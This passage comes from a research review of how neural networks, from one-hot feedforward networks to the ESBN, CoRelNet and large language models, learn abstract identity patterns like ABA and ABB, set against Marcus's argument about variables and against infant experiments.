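They blamed the earlier failures on codes that use separate units for separate items or properties. Weyde and Kopparti (2018), for instance, found in *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks* that standard networks with one-hot codes classified new patterns correctly only 50% to 55% of the time, where chance was 50%. With random vectors, every unit is active for every object, so every weight is trained.

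That cannot be the whole explanation, because every unit can also be active in the right-angled codes, and networks fail with those. The number of training vectors also matters. Tupper and Shahriari used 24 training letters in a space of 26 dimensions, which leaves at least two directions in which no training vector has a component. A thousand random vectors in ten dimensions leave no such direction, so any new vector is a combination of directions the network was trained on, and the theorem does not apply to it.

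The test was also easy in one respect, because two random vectors of ten numbers are rarely close together. A network that accepts *nearly* identical pairs would therefore score as well as one that accepts only identical pairs. Shultz and Bale's networks had learned such a near-identity relation. Pairs that differ only slightly would be needed to test whether the networks in this test learned something stricter.

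### ABA without counterexamples

Geiger and colleagues also trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that can learn what to keep in memory and what to discard, to predict the next item in a sequence. As in the infant experiments, the training sequences all followed the ABA pattern and had no labels.

They had to change the output, because a network with one output unit per word could not have predicted a new word. Their network instead produced a vector, and they counted the item with the closest vector as its prediction. The training set contained all 380 ABA sequences that can be made from 20 items. At test, the network received a new item and had to produce a different one, then return to the first and stop.

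The network succeeded with new items, but only after tens of thousands of training examples, or dozens of passes through the 380 sequences. It fitted the training sequences long before it could handle new ones. Earlier training on properties, which had sped up learning on the same–different task, made no clear difference here.

The best results came from vectors of only two numbers. Each item is a point on a flat surface, and new items probably fall among the 20 old ones. The network's output had to be closer to the correct point than to any other item in either vocabulary, so the copying was fairly precise. But this is generalisation between familiar points, and networks often do much worse beyond the range of their training, as Vilcu and Hadley had found with Shultz's network.

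Even so, the result answers Marcus's complaint about the teacher in Seidenberg and Elman's model, and the network completed new sequences instead of only telling two patterns apart.

### Equality between equalities

The psychologist David Premack had proposed a harder test of sameness, using two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. Premack suggested that passing this test might require a kind of symbolic thought that only language makes possible.

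A network with one hidden layer needed nearly 100,000 examples to learn this, and one with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000. Geiger and colleagues then took a network that had already learned simple equality and used it three times, once on each pair and once on the two hidden-layer patterns that resulted. It scored above chance with no training on the new task and was nearly perfect within 2,000 further examples.

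The case in which neither pair matches was consistently the hardest, and the hand-made solution suggests why. In that solution, a matching pair leaves all its hidden units at 0, so two matching pairs produce identical patterns. Two mismatched pairs produce patterns that differ from each other, so a network that compares the patterns will tend to answer "different" when it should answer "same".

The researchers acknowledged that the three-part arrangement was their own. They had worked out that the problem consists of three comparisons and connected the network accordingly. The experiment is good evidence that a network can reuse a learned comparison, but it doesn't show how a learner would discover that it should do so.

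### One set of weights for every word

Other researchers kept the one-hot code and changed the connections. Mitchell and Bowers, whose convolutional network had copied odd numbers perfectly, used the same idea to classify the original ABA and ABB sentences. They trained their network on the 32 sentences from the first infant experiment, with labels, and then tested it on that experiment's four test sentences.

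For each of the 12 words, the network receives three numbers showing whether the word occurs in first, second and third position. In "wo fe wo", the numbers are 1 0 1 for "wo", 0 1 0 for "fe" and 0 0 0 for every other word. Each filter is a small set of weights that the network applies to every word's three numbers, passing on only the highest result. One filter detects ABA and another detects ABB.

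Suppose the ABA filter has the weights 1, −1, 1 and the ABB filter has −1, 1, 1. These values are only an illustration, but they do the job:

| Sentence | ABA filter | ABB filter | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| wo fe wo | 2 for "wo", −1 for "fe", highest 2 | 0 for "wo", 1 for "fe", highest 1 | ABA |
| wo fe fe | 1 for "wo", 0 for "fe", highest 1 | −1 for "wo", 2 for "fe", highest 2 | ABB |

Training on "ga" and "ti" changes the filters, which also apply to "wo" and "fe", so no word has untrained weights. Over 100 random starts, this network classified all the test sentences correctly. A version with separate weights for each word averaged 45%, about what guessing would give. Both versions learned the training sentences perfectly.

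Marcus had agreed with McClelland and Plaut that generalisation depends on shared units. Here the new words share no input units with the old ones, but they share weights.

The theorem does not apply because swapping two words in one position now affects the network's output. Exchanging "wo" and "fe" in third place turns 1 0 1 and 0 1 0 into 1 0 0 and 0 1 1, and the filters respond differently to those. The twin argument required a twin with the weights of two words exchanged in one position only, and no such twin can exist here because every word has the same weights. Exchanging "wo" and "fe" in every position does not affect the output, but this is harmless because it turns one ABA sentence into another.

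Because the network treats all words the same way, it cannot learn anything about a particular word. It could never learn that "di" comes last, as the nine-month-olds in Gerken's experiment apparently did. Mitchell and Bowers were asking what networks can do, and did not offer theirs as a model of infants. They also thought that the details of convolution are probably unrealistic as an account of the brain.

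### Copying parts of words

Many languages form words by copying, which linguists call reduplication. In Karao, a language of the Philippines, "manbakal" means that two people fight each other, and "manbabakal" means that more than two do. Some linguists, following Marcus, took reduplication as evidence that speakers' minds contain variables.

In 2017 Brandon Prickett also thought that a standard kind of network could not model reduplication, and he titled his paper *Vanilla Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Nets cannot Model Reduplication*. These networks have two recurrent parts, an encoder that takes in a string one sound at a time and a decoder that then produces another string.

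Prickett and two colleagues soon found that a change in training made a large difference. The change was dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each update so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. They trained networks to turn syllables such as "ba" into "baba", with each sound coded as a list of features, and then tested them on three kinds of new syllable:

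| What was new at test | Successes without dropout | Successes with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| The syllable, made of familiar sounds | 22 of 25 | Not reported |
| A consonant, made of familiar features | 6 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| A feature value, such as a nasal sound after training on none | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

Marcus would have predicted the result in the last row. The networks had learned to copy features, but they could not copy a value that had never varied in training.

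Whether people can do so is uncertain. Iris Berent had argued that they can, because Hebrew speakers dislike word stems whose first two consonants are the same and extend this judgement to the English "th" sound in "thing", which Hebrew lacks. Prickett's team replied that, on a standard analysis, "th" is a new combination of features that Hebrew already uses. If they are right, the Hebrew evidence does not show that people generalise further than the network does.

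Prickett, Traylor and Pater then simulated the 1999 infant experiments in *Learning reduplication with a neural network that lacks explicit variables* (2022). Their network received the first two syllables of a sentence and had to predict the third. It used 11 phonetic features for each sound and a dropout rate of 85%. They reported that it reproduced the results of all three experiments. It also passed a later test with AAA sentences, which Altmann's 2002 network had failed.

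The network succeeded only if it had first been trained on the syllables used in the experiment. Unlike Seidenberg and Elman's method, this earlier training contained no information about which syllables matched. The team compared it to the experience infants have with English syllables before the experiment.

The failure with new feature values suggests why the practice was necessary. The second and third infant experiments controlled for voicing, so a network with no other experience would face a new feature value at test. Marcus had found in 1998 that one earlier task was not enough to help his networks, so the kind of earlier experience clearly matters, and perhaps dropout does too.

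Prickett and colleagues left out attention, a mechanism that lets the decoder draw directly on individual parts of the input, because they thought critics might count it as a kind of variable. But in *Probing RNN Encoder-Decoder Generalization of Subregular Functions using Reduplication* (2020), Nelson, Dolatian and colleagues, including Prickett, had found attention both necessary and sufficient for general copying in their simulations. So networks without attention could learn some kinds of copying, but their success depended heavily on the task and the training.

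### Refutation or confirmation

The two sides now largely agreed on Marcus's narrower claim. Geiger and colleagues accepted that ordinary networks cannot extend sameness to new items if each item or property has its own on–off unit, and they gave essentially the same reason that Marcus gave in 1998. Every success with new items depended on a different way of encoding the items, shared weights or earlier training. The theorem explains why some such change was needed, since a plain one-hot feedforward network has no basis for connecting Y in one position with Y in another.

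The results gave less support to his broader claim that only a system with variables can make such generalisations. In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus had argued that when each item has several units, ordinary training cannot ensure that a network treats them all in the same way. Geiger's same–different network had ten units per item and no built-in means of comparing items, yet it learned to generalise through ordinary training. It is a stronger counterexample than Shultz's network, which depended on a convenient numerical code for a few syllables.

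The convolutional network fits Marcus's position much better. Its designers built it to treat every word the same way, which is a large part of what he meant by an operation over variables. Mitchell and Bowers described algebraic rules and shared weights as two ways to achieve the same symmetry. A rule with variables is stated once, without mentioning any particular word, while their network has a copy of the rule for every word. They also pointed out that in 2018 Marcus had listed a similar property, the ability to recognise an object wherever it appears in an image, among the things a humanlike mind needs from birth.

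The theorem does not establish whether the basis for comparison is innate or comes from experience. Geiger's results show that experience can be enough in principle, but a network that needs 1,000 labelled pairs, or dozens of passes through 380 sequences, is a poor match for an infant who hears 48 sentences. The infant's earlier months of listening to speech might make up the difference, but nobody had shown that they do.

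Researchers still argued about what counts as a variable, but more precisely. Prickett and colleagues called a variable "explicit" only if the modeller builds it into the design, the input code or the earlier training. By that definition, a network can start without variables and develop something like them as it learns. Geiger and colleagues thought the dispute was becoming one about words, but they also described a way to test whether a network has a variable. A researcher can alter an internal pattern in a trained network and check whether the output changes as it would if that pattern held the variable's value. Geiger and others had already found patterns that behaved this way in networks trained on other tasks, but Marcus had no such evidence about Shultz's network.

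## Networks designed to compare items, 2018 to 2024

While some researchers were showing that ordinary networks could learn to recognise sameness, others built a comparison between items into the network and left it to learn the rest, as Dominey and Ramus had done in 2000 with their repetition detector. The newer teams also tested where in the network a comparison helps and how few training items the network then needs.

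### Units that subtract

Weyde and Kopparti first tested networks that had no special design for comparing items. Their sequences used 12 letters in a one-hot code, six for training and six for the test. They tried feed-forward networks, simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, which are a simpler relative of the LSTM. All of the networks learned the training sequences perfectly, but they classified sequences of new letters little or no better than chance. When they had to predict the third letter, they were never right, although random guessing would succeed 8.3% of the time. They mostly predicted letters from the training set.

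Marcus's equations predict these failures, but they don't predict the failure in another test, where all 12 letters occurred in training and only the sequences were new. A network might train on "ede", for example, and then be tested on "ded". Accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. Weyde and Kopparti concluded that activating every input unit in training is not enough. But the networks trained for only ten passes through the data, with one weight update per pass. Geiger's LSTM had fitted its training sequences long before it could handle new ones, so longer training might have helped here too.

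Weyde and Kopparti's remedy was a unit that computes the absolute difference between two inputs, $|x-y|$. There is one for each letter and each pair of positions, and fixed connections add up the results for each pair. With a one-hot code, the total is 0 if the two letters match and 2 if they don't, whatever the letters are:

| Pattern | Positions 1 and 2 | Positions 1 and 3 | Positions 2 and 3 |
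|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| ABB | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| AAB | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| AAA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ABC | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A single weighted sum can now pick out ABA. Adding the first and last columns and subtracting the middle one gives 4 for ABA, 2 for ABC and 0 for the rest. But the networks made good use of the differences only if they arrived at the right layer:

| Difference units | Accuracy on ABA against ABB | Accuracy on ABA against all others |
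|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% to 55% |
| Separate differences, as extra inputs | 50% to 65% | 50% to 55% |
| Totals for each pair, as extra inputs | 75% | 65% to 70% |
| Totals for each pair, joined to the hidden layer | 100% | 100% |

The gap between the last two rows surprised Weyde and Kopparti, since both networks have the same information. One likely reason is that totals in the hidden layer connect directly to the output, which can then learn the weighted sum above. Totals that enter as inputs are first mixed with signals about particular letters.

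Prediction was harder because the network also had to produce the right letter. With the totals in the hidden layer, the LSTM reached only 20% on ABA and 22% on ABB, and the other networks stayed at 0%. Weyde and Kopparti then added a part that predicts which earlier letters the next one will match, with fixed connections that raise the probability of those letters. Every network then scored 100%. This design is close to the "copy" instruction that Marcus had proposed, and the network only had to learn what to copy.

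Networks with difference units could still learn about particular letters, which Mitchell and Bowers's shared weights had prevented. In a test with four classes, such as "ABA beginning with a", feed-forward networks scored 23% and recurrent networks 42% without the units, and both scored 100% with them. The most elaborate version also predicted the next character in English books and the next note in folk songs slightly better than plain networks did.

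Kopparti and Weyde (2019), in *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks*, tested whether plain networks could learn to judge if two strings of 0s and 1s are equal, given better conditions. Going from one hidden layer to five raised accuracy from 55% to 61%, and training on 95% of the possible data raised it to at most 68%. With difference units in the hidden layer, accuracy was about 100%. The plain networks' low accuracy is hard to reconcile with Geiger's results, in which plain networks learned almost the same task. However, Kopparti and Weyde varied depth and width only with three-digit strings, of which there are just eight, so those tests gave a network very little to generalise from.

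The networks also had to judge whether one string was the reverse of the other. This requires the same kind of matching, but pairs the first digit of one string with the last digit of the other. The difference units raised accuracy only to 58% on this task, because the designers had already fixed which inputs the units compared.

### A longer memory and a supply of new syllables

In *Pre-Wiring and Pre-Training*, Alhama and Zuidema (2018) thought that modellers had paid too little attention to a network's state before the experiment. They changed both its initial connections and its prior training, which was less specific than building in a comparison between items.

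They first repeated Marcus's simulation of the second infant experiment with phonetic features, running the simple recurrent network 16 times with each of 160 combinations of settings. On the test sentences used with the infants, fewer than 2% of the combinations gave a significant difference in the right direction. This supplies much of the detail that the 1999 article left out.

Their own model was an echo state network, a recurrent network in which training changes only the weights to the output. They added a delay line to it, a chain of layers, each of which copies its pattern to the next at every step. After "le di", the pattern for "di" is in the first layer and the pattern for "le" is in the second. The output only has to copy the second layer to complete an ABA sentence, but it still has to learn this one feature at a time.

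On a larger set of test sentences, the delay line raised the share of settings that correctly favoured ABA from 1.5% to 11.3%. The share for ABB changed little, from 60.5% to 57.5%. Even the best settings rarely completed more than 12% of new ABA sentences or 20% of new ABB sentences correctly. So a model can pass the infants' test without being able to complete the pattern, and Alhama and Zuidema suspected that the same might be true of infants.

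They also changed the training. The network first learned sentences made from four A syllables and four B syllables, as in the infant experiment. Then they replaced one syllable of each type with a new one and continued training from the existing weights. After many of the 100 rounds, the network with the delay line completed new sentences of both patterns with high accuracy. Without the delay line, the same training left accuracy near 0 for ABA and mostly around 20% for ABB, so the network needed both changes.

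Alhama and Zuidema argue that constant novelty pushes the network towards a solution that also works for the next new syllable. This is plausible, but over 100 rounds the network is trained on about 200 syllables, which probably vary in features that the first eight had in common. That alone would bring the test syllables inside Marcus's training space. Training a network on all 200 syllables at once would have separated the two explanations, but they report no such test. Every round also used the same pattern as the later test, whereas infants have not had 100 rounds of ABA before the experiment. Alhama and Zuidema left prior experience with an unrelated grammar to future work.

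### Separate memories for items and roles

The most successful of these designs keeps the part of the network that learns the rule from ever receiving the items. Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, called it the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN). Its memory is a table with two columns. One holds item codes, which an encoder computes from each image or sound. The other holds role codes, which come from a recurrent network called the controller. When a new item arrives, the following happens:

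1. The encoder turns it into an item code.
2. The controller produces a role code, using only its own previous state and what it last received from memory.
3. The network multiplies the new item code by each stored item code, entry by entry, and adds up the results. This gives a similarity score for each row of the table.
4. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the stored *role* codes.
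5. The controller receives that average at the next step, together with a confidence value that is high if the match was good.
6. The new item code and the new role code go into the table as a new row.

Suppose the sequence is "wo fe wo", identical syllables have a similarity of 4, and different ones have a similarity of 0. The weights for the third syllable are then $e^4/(e^4+e^0) = 0.98$ for the stored "wo" and 0.02 for "fe". If the network has learned to compute confidence by subtracting 2 from the similarity and applying an S-shaped curve, a match gives 0.88 and a mismatch gives 0.12.

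| Syllable | Weights on stored syllables | What the controller receives next | New row in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| wo | none, as the table is empty | zeros | wo, role 1 |
| fe | 1 on "wo" | role 1, confidence 0.12 | fe, role 2 |
| wo | 0.98 on "wo", 0.02 on "fe" | almost entirely role 1, confidence 0.87 | wo, role 3 |

After the last syllable of "wo fe wo", the controller receives role 1, which in effect identifies the current item as the one in that role. After "wo fe fe", it would receive role 2. If the similarities between syllables were the same, "ga ti ga" would give the controller the same numbers as "wo fe wo", so anything it learns from one sequence applies to the other. The theorem about swapped letters does not cover this network, because replacing the final "wo" with "fe" changes the role the controller receives.

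Webb and colleagues tested it with pictures of 100 written characters. Each problem showed one complete row in an ABA, ABB or AAA pattern and a second row with its last character missing, and the network had to choose the missing character from four options. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Except in the first row of this table, the test used only characters that had not appeared in training:

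| Characters in training | ESBN | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.6% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| 50 | 99.6% | 97.1% | 97.7% |
| 15 | 99.9% | 92.0% | 92.1% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 67.1% | 62.5% |

On a simpler same–different task, the team trained on just two characters, which allow four problems. The ESBN still judged the other 98 characters perfectly, while the transformer scored 72.3%. An encoder with random, untrained weights worked as well as a trained one, which makes sense if the encoder only has to give identical images the same code and different images different codes.

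Part of the success came from another step, which every network in the table had. Before any comparison, the modellers adjusted each number in the item codes by subtracting its average over the problem and dividing by its spread. For a pair of identical images, this turns every number into 0. For two different images, it gives 1 for one image and −1 for the other wherever their codes differ, so the step is already a kind of comparison. Without it, the ESBN still scored 95.2% on the pattern task with five training characters, but it stayed at chance on the same–different task. Webb and colleagues note that it had failed to learn the training problems for the same–different task and that more tuning might have helped.

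They also examined the role codes of a network trained on a related puzzle, in which the second row contains the same three characters as the first in any order. The codes for the first three positions were nearly the same for training characters and new ones, so the controller had learned something like "first image" and "second image", roles that nobody had specified in advance.

A companion model can also use the table in reverse, looking up the item stored with a role code, so it can produce an answer instead of choosing one. Sinha, Webb and Cohen (2020), in *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning*, trained it on the same puzzle with only three of the 100 items, which allow 36 problems. It was nearly perfect on the other 97. However, its encoder and decoder had already been trained on all 100 items, so the test items were new only to the part that learned the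 rule. When all the parts were trained together, the model could still choose the right answer among unfamiliar characters, but it could not draw them.

These networks learn from far less data than Geiger's did, but from more than the infants had. The ESBN learned its training problems in 100 to 200 updates, each based on 32 problems with the correct answers supplied.

### The relational bottleneck

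*On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (2022) describes a network, CoRelNet, that does without the memory and the role codes. It computes the similarity between every pair of items and passes only the resulting table to an ordinary network. With 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, before some rescaling, the tables for two of the patterns are

$$\text{ABA: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{ABB: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

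In one task, a network had to decide whether two rows of shapes followed the same pattern, such as AAB. With new shapes, CoRelNet scored 97.7%, the ESBN 81.1% and a transformer 50.3%, where chance was 50%. So the similarities between shapes were enough for this task, without the ESBN's more complicated memory.

Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, gave the general idea its name. A relational bottleneck is any mechanism that lets only relations between items pass from perception to the later stages of a network. Their formal version starts from the theory of information bottlenecks. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the correct answer and $Z$ a compressed version of $X$, and let $I(X;Z)$ be the mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A good compression minimises

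$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

The first term penalises $Z$ for keeping details of the input, the second rewards it for keeping whatever predicts the answer, and $\beta$ sets the balance. Finding the best $Z$ is very hard in general. The relational bottleneck narrows the search by allowing only compressions of the form

$$R = \{r(x_i, x_j)\}_{i \neq j}, \qquad \text{for example } r(x_i,x_j) = \langle \phi(x_i), \phi(x_j)\rangle$$

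where $\phi$ is a learned encoder and the angle brackets stand for the multiply-and-add similarity that the ESBN uses. Nothing is lost if $I(R;Y) = I(X;Y)$, that is, if the relations contain everything in the input that helps to predict the answer. Webb, Frankland and colleagues call a task relational when such an $R$ exists.

Deciding between ABA and ABB is relational in this sense, but deciding whether a sentence ends in "di" is not, because "le le di" and "wi wi je" have the same relations between their syllables. In practice, the bottleneck can still let through information about the identity of individual syllables. If the encoder gave "di" a larger code than other syllables, all of its similarity scores would be larger, and a later stage could use that to recognise it.

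A task in the 2022 paper clearly illustrates the drawback. The networks saw two objects and had to say whether they shared a colour, a shape, both or neither. The transformer scored 89.1%, CoRelNet 47.2% and the ESBN 31.2%, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. CoRelNet and the ESBN reduce each pair to a single similarity score, and a medium score could mean either the same colour or the same shape. A network could compute separate scores for colour and shape, but then someone or something has to determine which comparisons matter.

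Webb, Frankland and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasoning also depends on what they are reasoning about, and suggest a softer bottleneck that lets some information about the items through. In *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures*, Altabaa and Lafferty (2024) similarly gave a transformer one set of components that pass on the features of items and another that pass on relations between them. They report that it learned language and image tasks from less data than a standard transformer. They also observe that earlier designs of this kind had succeeded mainly on artificial tasks, which seriously limits what can be concluded about learning in general from the ESBN's 99%. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) applies the mixed design to language models that have to learn from limited text.

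### A mild bias or variable binding?

Webb, Sinha and Cohen say that symbol-like codes emerge in the ESBN through learning, without any symbolic machinery. But they also say that the capacity for variable binding is "explicitly built into the ESBN", and conclude that this capacity is necessary for human-like abstraction. This second description is close to Marcus's position in *The Algebraic Mind*.

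The ESBN can reasonably be described as learning with a mild bias. Its designers did not build the ABA rule into the controller or program it to keep track of a first and a second item. The controller learned the role codes and the rule by ordinary backpropagation, and the same design worked on four different tasks. Webb, Frankland and colleagues also describe a longer-term study in which the ESBN learned to count somewhat as children do, slowly up to about four and then much faster.

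A role code in the ESBN can be bound to any item and works the same way whatever the item is, which is almost word for word Marcus's definition of a variable. The designers built in the binding and the comparison before training, and Weyde and Kopparti's best predictor has even more of its solution built in. Webb, Frankland and colleagues present the relational bottleneck as a reconciliation of the two traditions. That seems right for these networks, which learned rules that use the variables their designers had supplied. Marcus had called for variables but had never explained how such rules are learned.

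It is harder to accept that built-in binding is "necessary". The transformer and the LSTM have no separate memories for roles and items, yet with 15 training characters they completed patterns in new characters about 92% of the time. Without the adjustment to the item codes, they did so 85% and 74% of the time, respectively. The ESBN's design clearly allowed it to succeed with five training characters instead of 15 or 50. Being able to learn from less matters a great deal for infants, but this advantage does not show that a learner without built-in binding must fail.

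The ESBN also makes a prediction about infants that its designers did not test. Its memory does not fade, and it compares a new item with every stored item in the same way, so there is no obvious reason why "ga ti ti" should be easier for it than "ga ti ga". The newborn studies suggest that "ga ti ti" is easier for infants, which would mean that they start with something more limited than the ESBN's comparison.

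## Transformers and large language models on abstract patterns, 2023 to 2026

The ordinary transformer that Webb and colleagues compared with the ESBN had no separate memory for roles, but it had a built-in way of comparing items, called attention. Large language models also have attention, because they are transformers trained to predict the next piece of text. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers worked out when training leads a transformer to use attention for patterns like ABA, and found parts of language models that behave much like Marcus's variables.

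### How attention compares and copies

A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a code for each one in a table. The code is a list of numbers that training adjusts, and a token starts with the same code wherever it occurs. Attention heads then let each position draw information from earlier positions. If $x_i$ is the code at the current position and $x_j$ is the code at an earlier one, a head computes

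$$\text{score}_{ij} = x_i\, M\, x_j^{\top}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \text{share}_{ij}\; x_j V$$

Here $M$ and $V$ are tables of trained weights. The shares come from the scores and add up to 1, so a position with a high score contributes most of the output.

Suppose that $M$ multiplies the two codes entry by entry and adds up the results, as the ESBN does. If "wo" is (1, 1, −1, 1) and "fe" is (1, −1, 1, 1), then "wo" has a score of 4 with itself and 0 with "fe". The third syllable of "wo fe wo" therefore draws far more from the first syllable than from the second. If $V$ also passes codes on unchanged, a head that attends to "wo" outputs the code for "wo". The network's last step compares this output with the code of every token and chooses the closest, which is "wo".

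Neither step depends on which syllable "wo" is. The same $M$ and $V$ apply to every position and token, so a head that can compare and copy some tokens may be able to do so with others. The invariance theorem does not rule this out, because exchanging two tokens in only one position changes which codes match. But $M$ and $V$ start with random values, and training may turn them into either a general comparison or one that works only for the codes used in training.

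### Comparing symbols that were never in training

In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023), Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues proved that a transformer can learn the general comparison if its training is varied enough. They studied templates, which are strings with placeholders, such as αβα for ABA. A network trains on templates filled with one set of symbols, then must label the same templates filled with symbols absent from training.

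The simplest task has two templates, αα ("same") and αβ ("different"). Suppose a network trained on AA, BB and AB is given CC. A very wide network in effect labels a new string by its similarity to the training strings. In a fully connected network, that similarity depends only on how many positions hold the same symbol in both strings. CC shares no symbols with any training string, so the network has no basis for choosing a label. In a transformer, the similarity also depends on which positions match *within* each string. The two positions match in CC, AA and BB but not in AB, so the transformer can label CC correctly.

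Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that fully connected networks fail on new symbols however much data they receive. For the transformer, they proved that the error is very probably no larger than

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\rho}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $C$ is a constant and $\delta$ sets how much risk of a larger error one accepts. The variety of the data is $\rho$, which is 1 divided by the highest proportion of a template's examples in which any one symbol appears. If 100 symbols are equally common, each appears in 2% of the αβ pairs, so $\rho$ is 50. More examples with the same 100 symbols reduce only the first term. Halving the second term takes 400 symbols.

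The theorem covers a very wide one-layer transformer in which training changes only the final weights. The attention weights keep their random starting values, so information about which positions match is available without training attention.

Copying a symbol that was absent from training was harder. Suppose a transformer learns to answer A with A, B with B and C with C, and then receives D. Training changes $V$ mainly in the directions of the codes for A, B and C. If codes are long and random, the code for D is nearly at right angles to the other three, so the changes barely affect how $V$ acts on it. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that early training then does not improve the answer to D, and in their experiments transformers with longer codes did worse.

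They proposed two small changes. Replacing $M$ with $M + aI$ adds a direct comparison of the codes, and replacing $V$ with $V + bI$ adds a direct copy. Here $I$ is a fixed table that leaves codes unchanged, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers learned for each head. The first change let transformers learn some template tasks from about a tenth of the data, and the second let them copy unseen symbols. Together the changes added 288 numbers to the 117 million in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and slightly improved its predictions of Wikipedia text. Its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, fell from 64.00 to 60.46 on one collection and from 16.83 to 16.40 on another.

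Boix-Adserà and colleagues concluded that Marcus's 1998 criticism holds for fully connected networks but not for transformers. This is right for tasks with a fixed set of labels, but Marcus's argument was about one-to-one mappings such as copying, where their standard transformer also failed. Their two repairs to the transformer are close to the "compare" and "copy" instructions that Marcus had suggested the brain might start with. But a designer may not need to supply the comparison, because some heads in a GPT-2 pretrained on ordinary text had developed weights resembling it. The pretrained model also learned to tell αβα from αββ more easily than one starting from random weights.

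### When an ordinary network learns sameness

Geiger and colleagues' fully connected networks learned to recognise sameness in new objects. This seems to conflict with the proof that such networks fail, but the two encode inputs differently. In the proof, a symbol in first place and the same symbol in second place are unrelated inputs, while Geiger and colleagues used the same random vector for an object in both places.

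Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, asked what else such a network needs. They began with a solution that uses only four hidden units. If $s(z)$ is the sum of the numbers in an object's vector, the network computes

$$f = |s(z_1) + s(z_2)| - k\,|s(z_1) - s(z_2)|$$

and answers "same" if $f$ is above 0. For identical objects the second term is 0, so the answer is right. For two different random objects, the answer is right with probability $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan k$, which is 50% if $k$ is 1, 94% if it is 10 and 99.4% if it is 100. The network therefore has to give differences far more weight than sums. Like Shultz's network, this one detects near-identity, because two different objects pass as the same if their sums are close enough.

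Whether training found a solution of this kind depended on what Tong and Pehlevan call richness, or how much the hidden layer changes during training. The hidden units of a "lazy" network keep weights close to their random starting values, so the output relies on nearly random features, while those of a "rich" network adapt to the task. The modeller can make a network lazier or richer by changing the scale of its output and its learning rate.

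Tong and Pehlevan tested rich and lazy networks on objects that had not occurred in training. Rich networks developed weights like those in the hand-built solution. They needed far fewer training objects than lazy networks, and the length of the vectors did not affect their accuracy. Lazy networks could also learn the task, but the number of training objects they needed grew, at worst, with the square of the vectors' length, so vectors ten times as long could require 100 times as many objects. Richness also helped in experiments with images.

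This may be one reason similar networks did so well for Geiger and so badly for Kopparti and Weyde, although those experiments differed in other ways too. It also means that one failed simulation is poor evidence against a whole type of network, unless the input code makes success impossible, as Marcus's one-hot code did.

### Inside a language model

Boix-Adserà's theorem shows what a transformer can learn, but not what a large language model has learned from ordinary text. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* by examining the internals of Meta's Llama-3.1 70B. Each prompt contained two complete sequences of random tokens and an unfinished one. For example, after "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", the model had to complete "ks ixe" with "ks". It was right 95% of the time, without any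 change to its weights.

Yang and colleagues proposed that three types of attention head do the work in turn:

| Type of head | Layers | Where it looks | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early | From the third item of each example to the earlier item that matches it | The position of that item, such as "first" |
| Symbolic induction | Middle | From the end of the prompt to the third items of the examples | The role that comes next, here "first item" |
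| Retrieval | Late | From the end of the prompt to the item with that role in the unfinished sequence | The token itself, "ks" |

The first step resembles Dominey and Ramus's repetition detector, but they built theirs by hand, whereas the heads in Llama developed during training.

To test the proposal, Yang and colleagues copied activity from one prompt into another, a method called patching. For example, the first prompt might contain "iac ilege iac" and the second "ilege iac iac". Both sequences end in "iac", but the final "iac" repeats the first item in the first prompt and the second item in the second. The researchers take a head's output at the final "iac" in the second prompt and put it into the first. This should change nothing if the output represents only the token, but if it represents the token's role, the model should switch from ABA to ABB and complete "ks ixe" with "ixe" instead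 of "ks".

The researchers measured how far each patch moved the model's preference from one answer to the other. If the model scores "ks" 5 points above "ixe" before the patch and 1 point below it afterward, the effect is 6. Relatively few heads had a significant effect, and these were in the predicted layers and positions. To test the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the two tokens of the unfinished sequence. Patching these heads then changed which token the model produced.

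Yang and colleagues used only 20 prompts for the patching, according to the first version of their paper, but other tests support the result. The probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero when they switched off the heads with the largest effects. When they switched off those with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's roughly 5,000 heads to get the same drop. They also trained a simple classifier to tell ABA from ABB using the output of the abstraction and induction heads, and it was over 98% accurate on prompts with entirely different tokens.

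Geiger and colleagues had recommended this kind of test for variables. Part of the heads' output represents the role in the same way whatever the token is, which is most of what Marcus meant by a variable. The roles are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs also contain some information about the particular tokens.

Yang and colleagues then tested 12 more models. With ten examples in the prompt, all nine models from the Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 families were nearly perfect and had all three types of head. The four versions of GPT-2, from 2019, did poorly and showed no robust sign of abstraction heads. The nine successful models came out in 2024 and are far weaker than the best models at the end of 2026, so completing ABA and ABB patterns is no longer difficult for language models.

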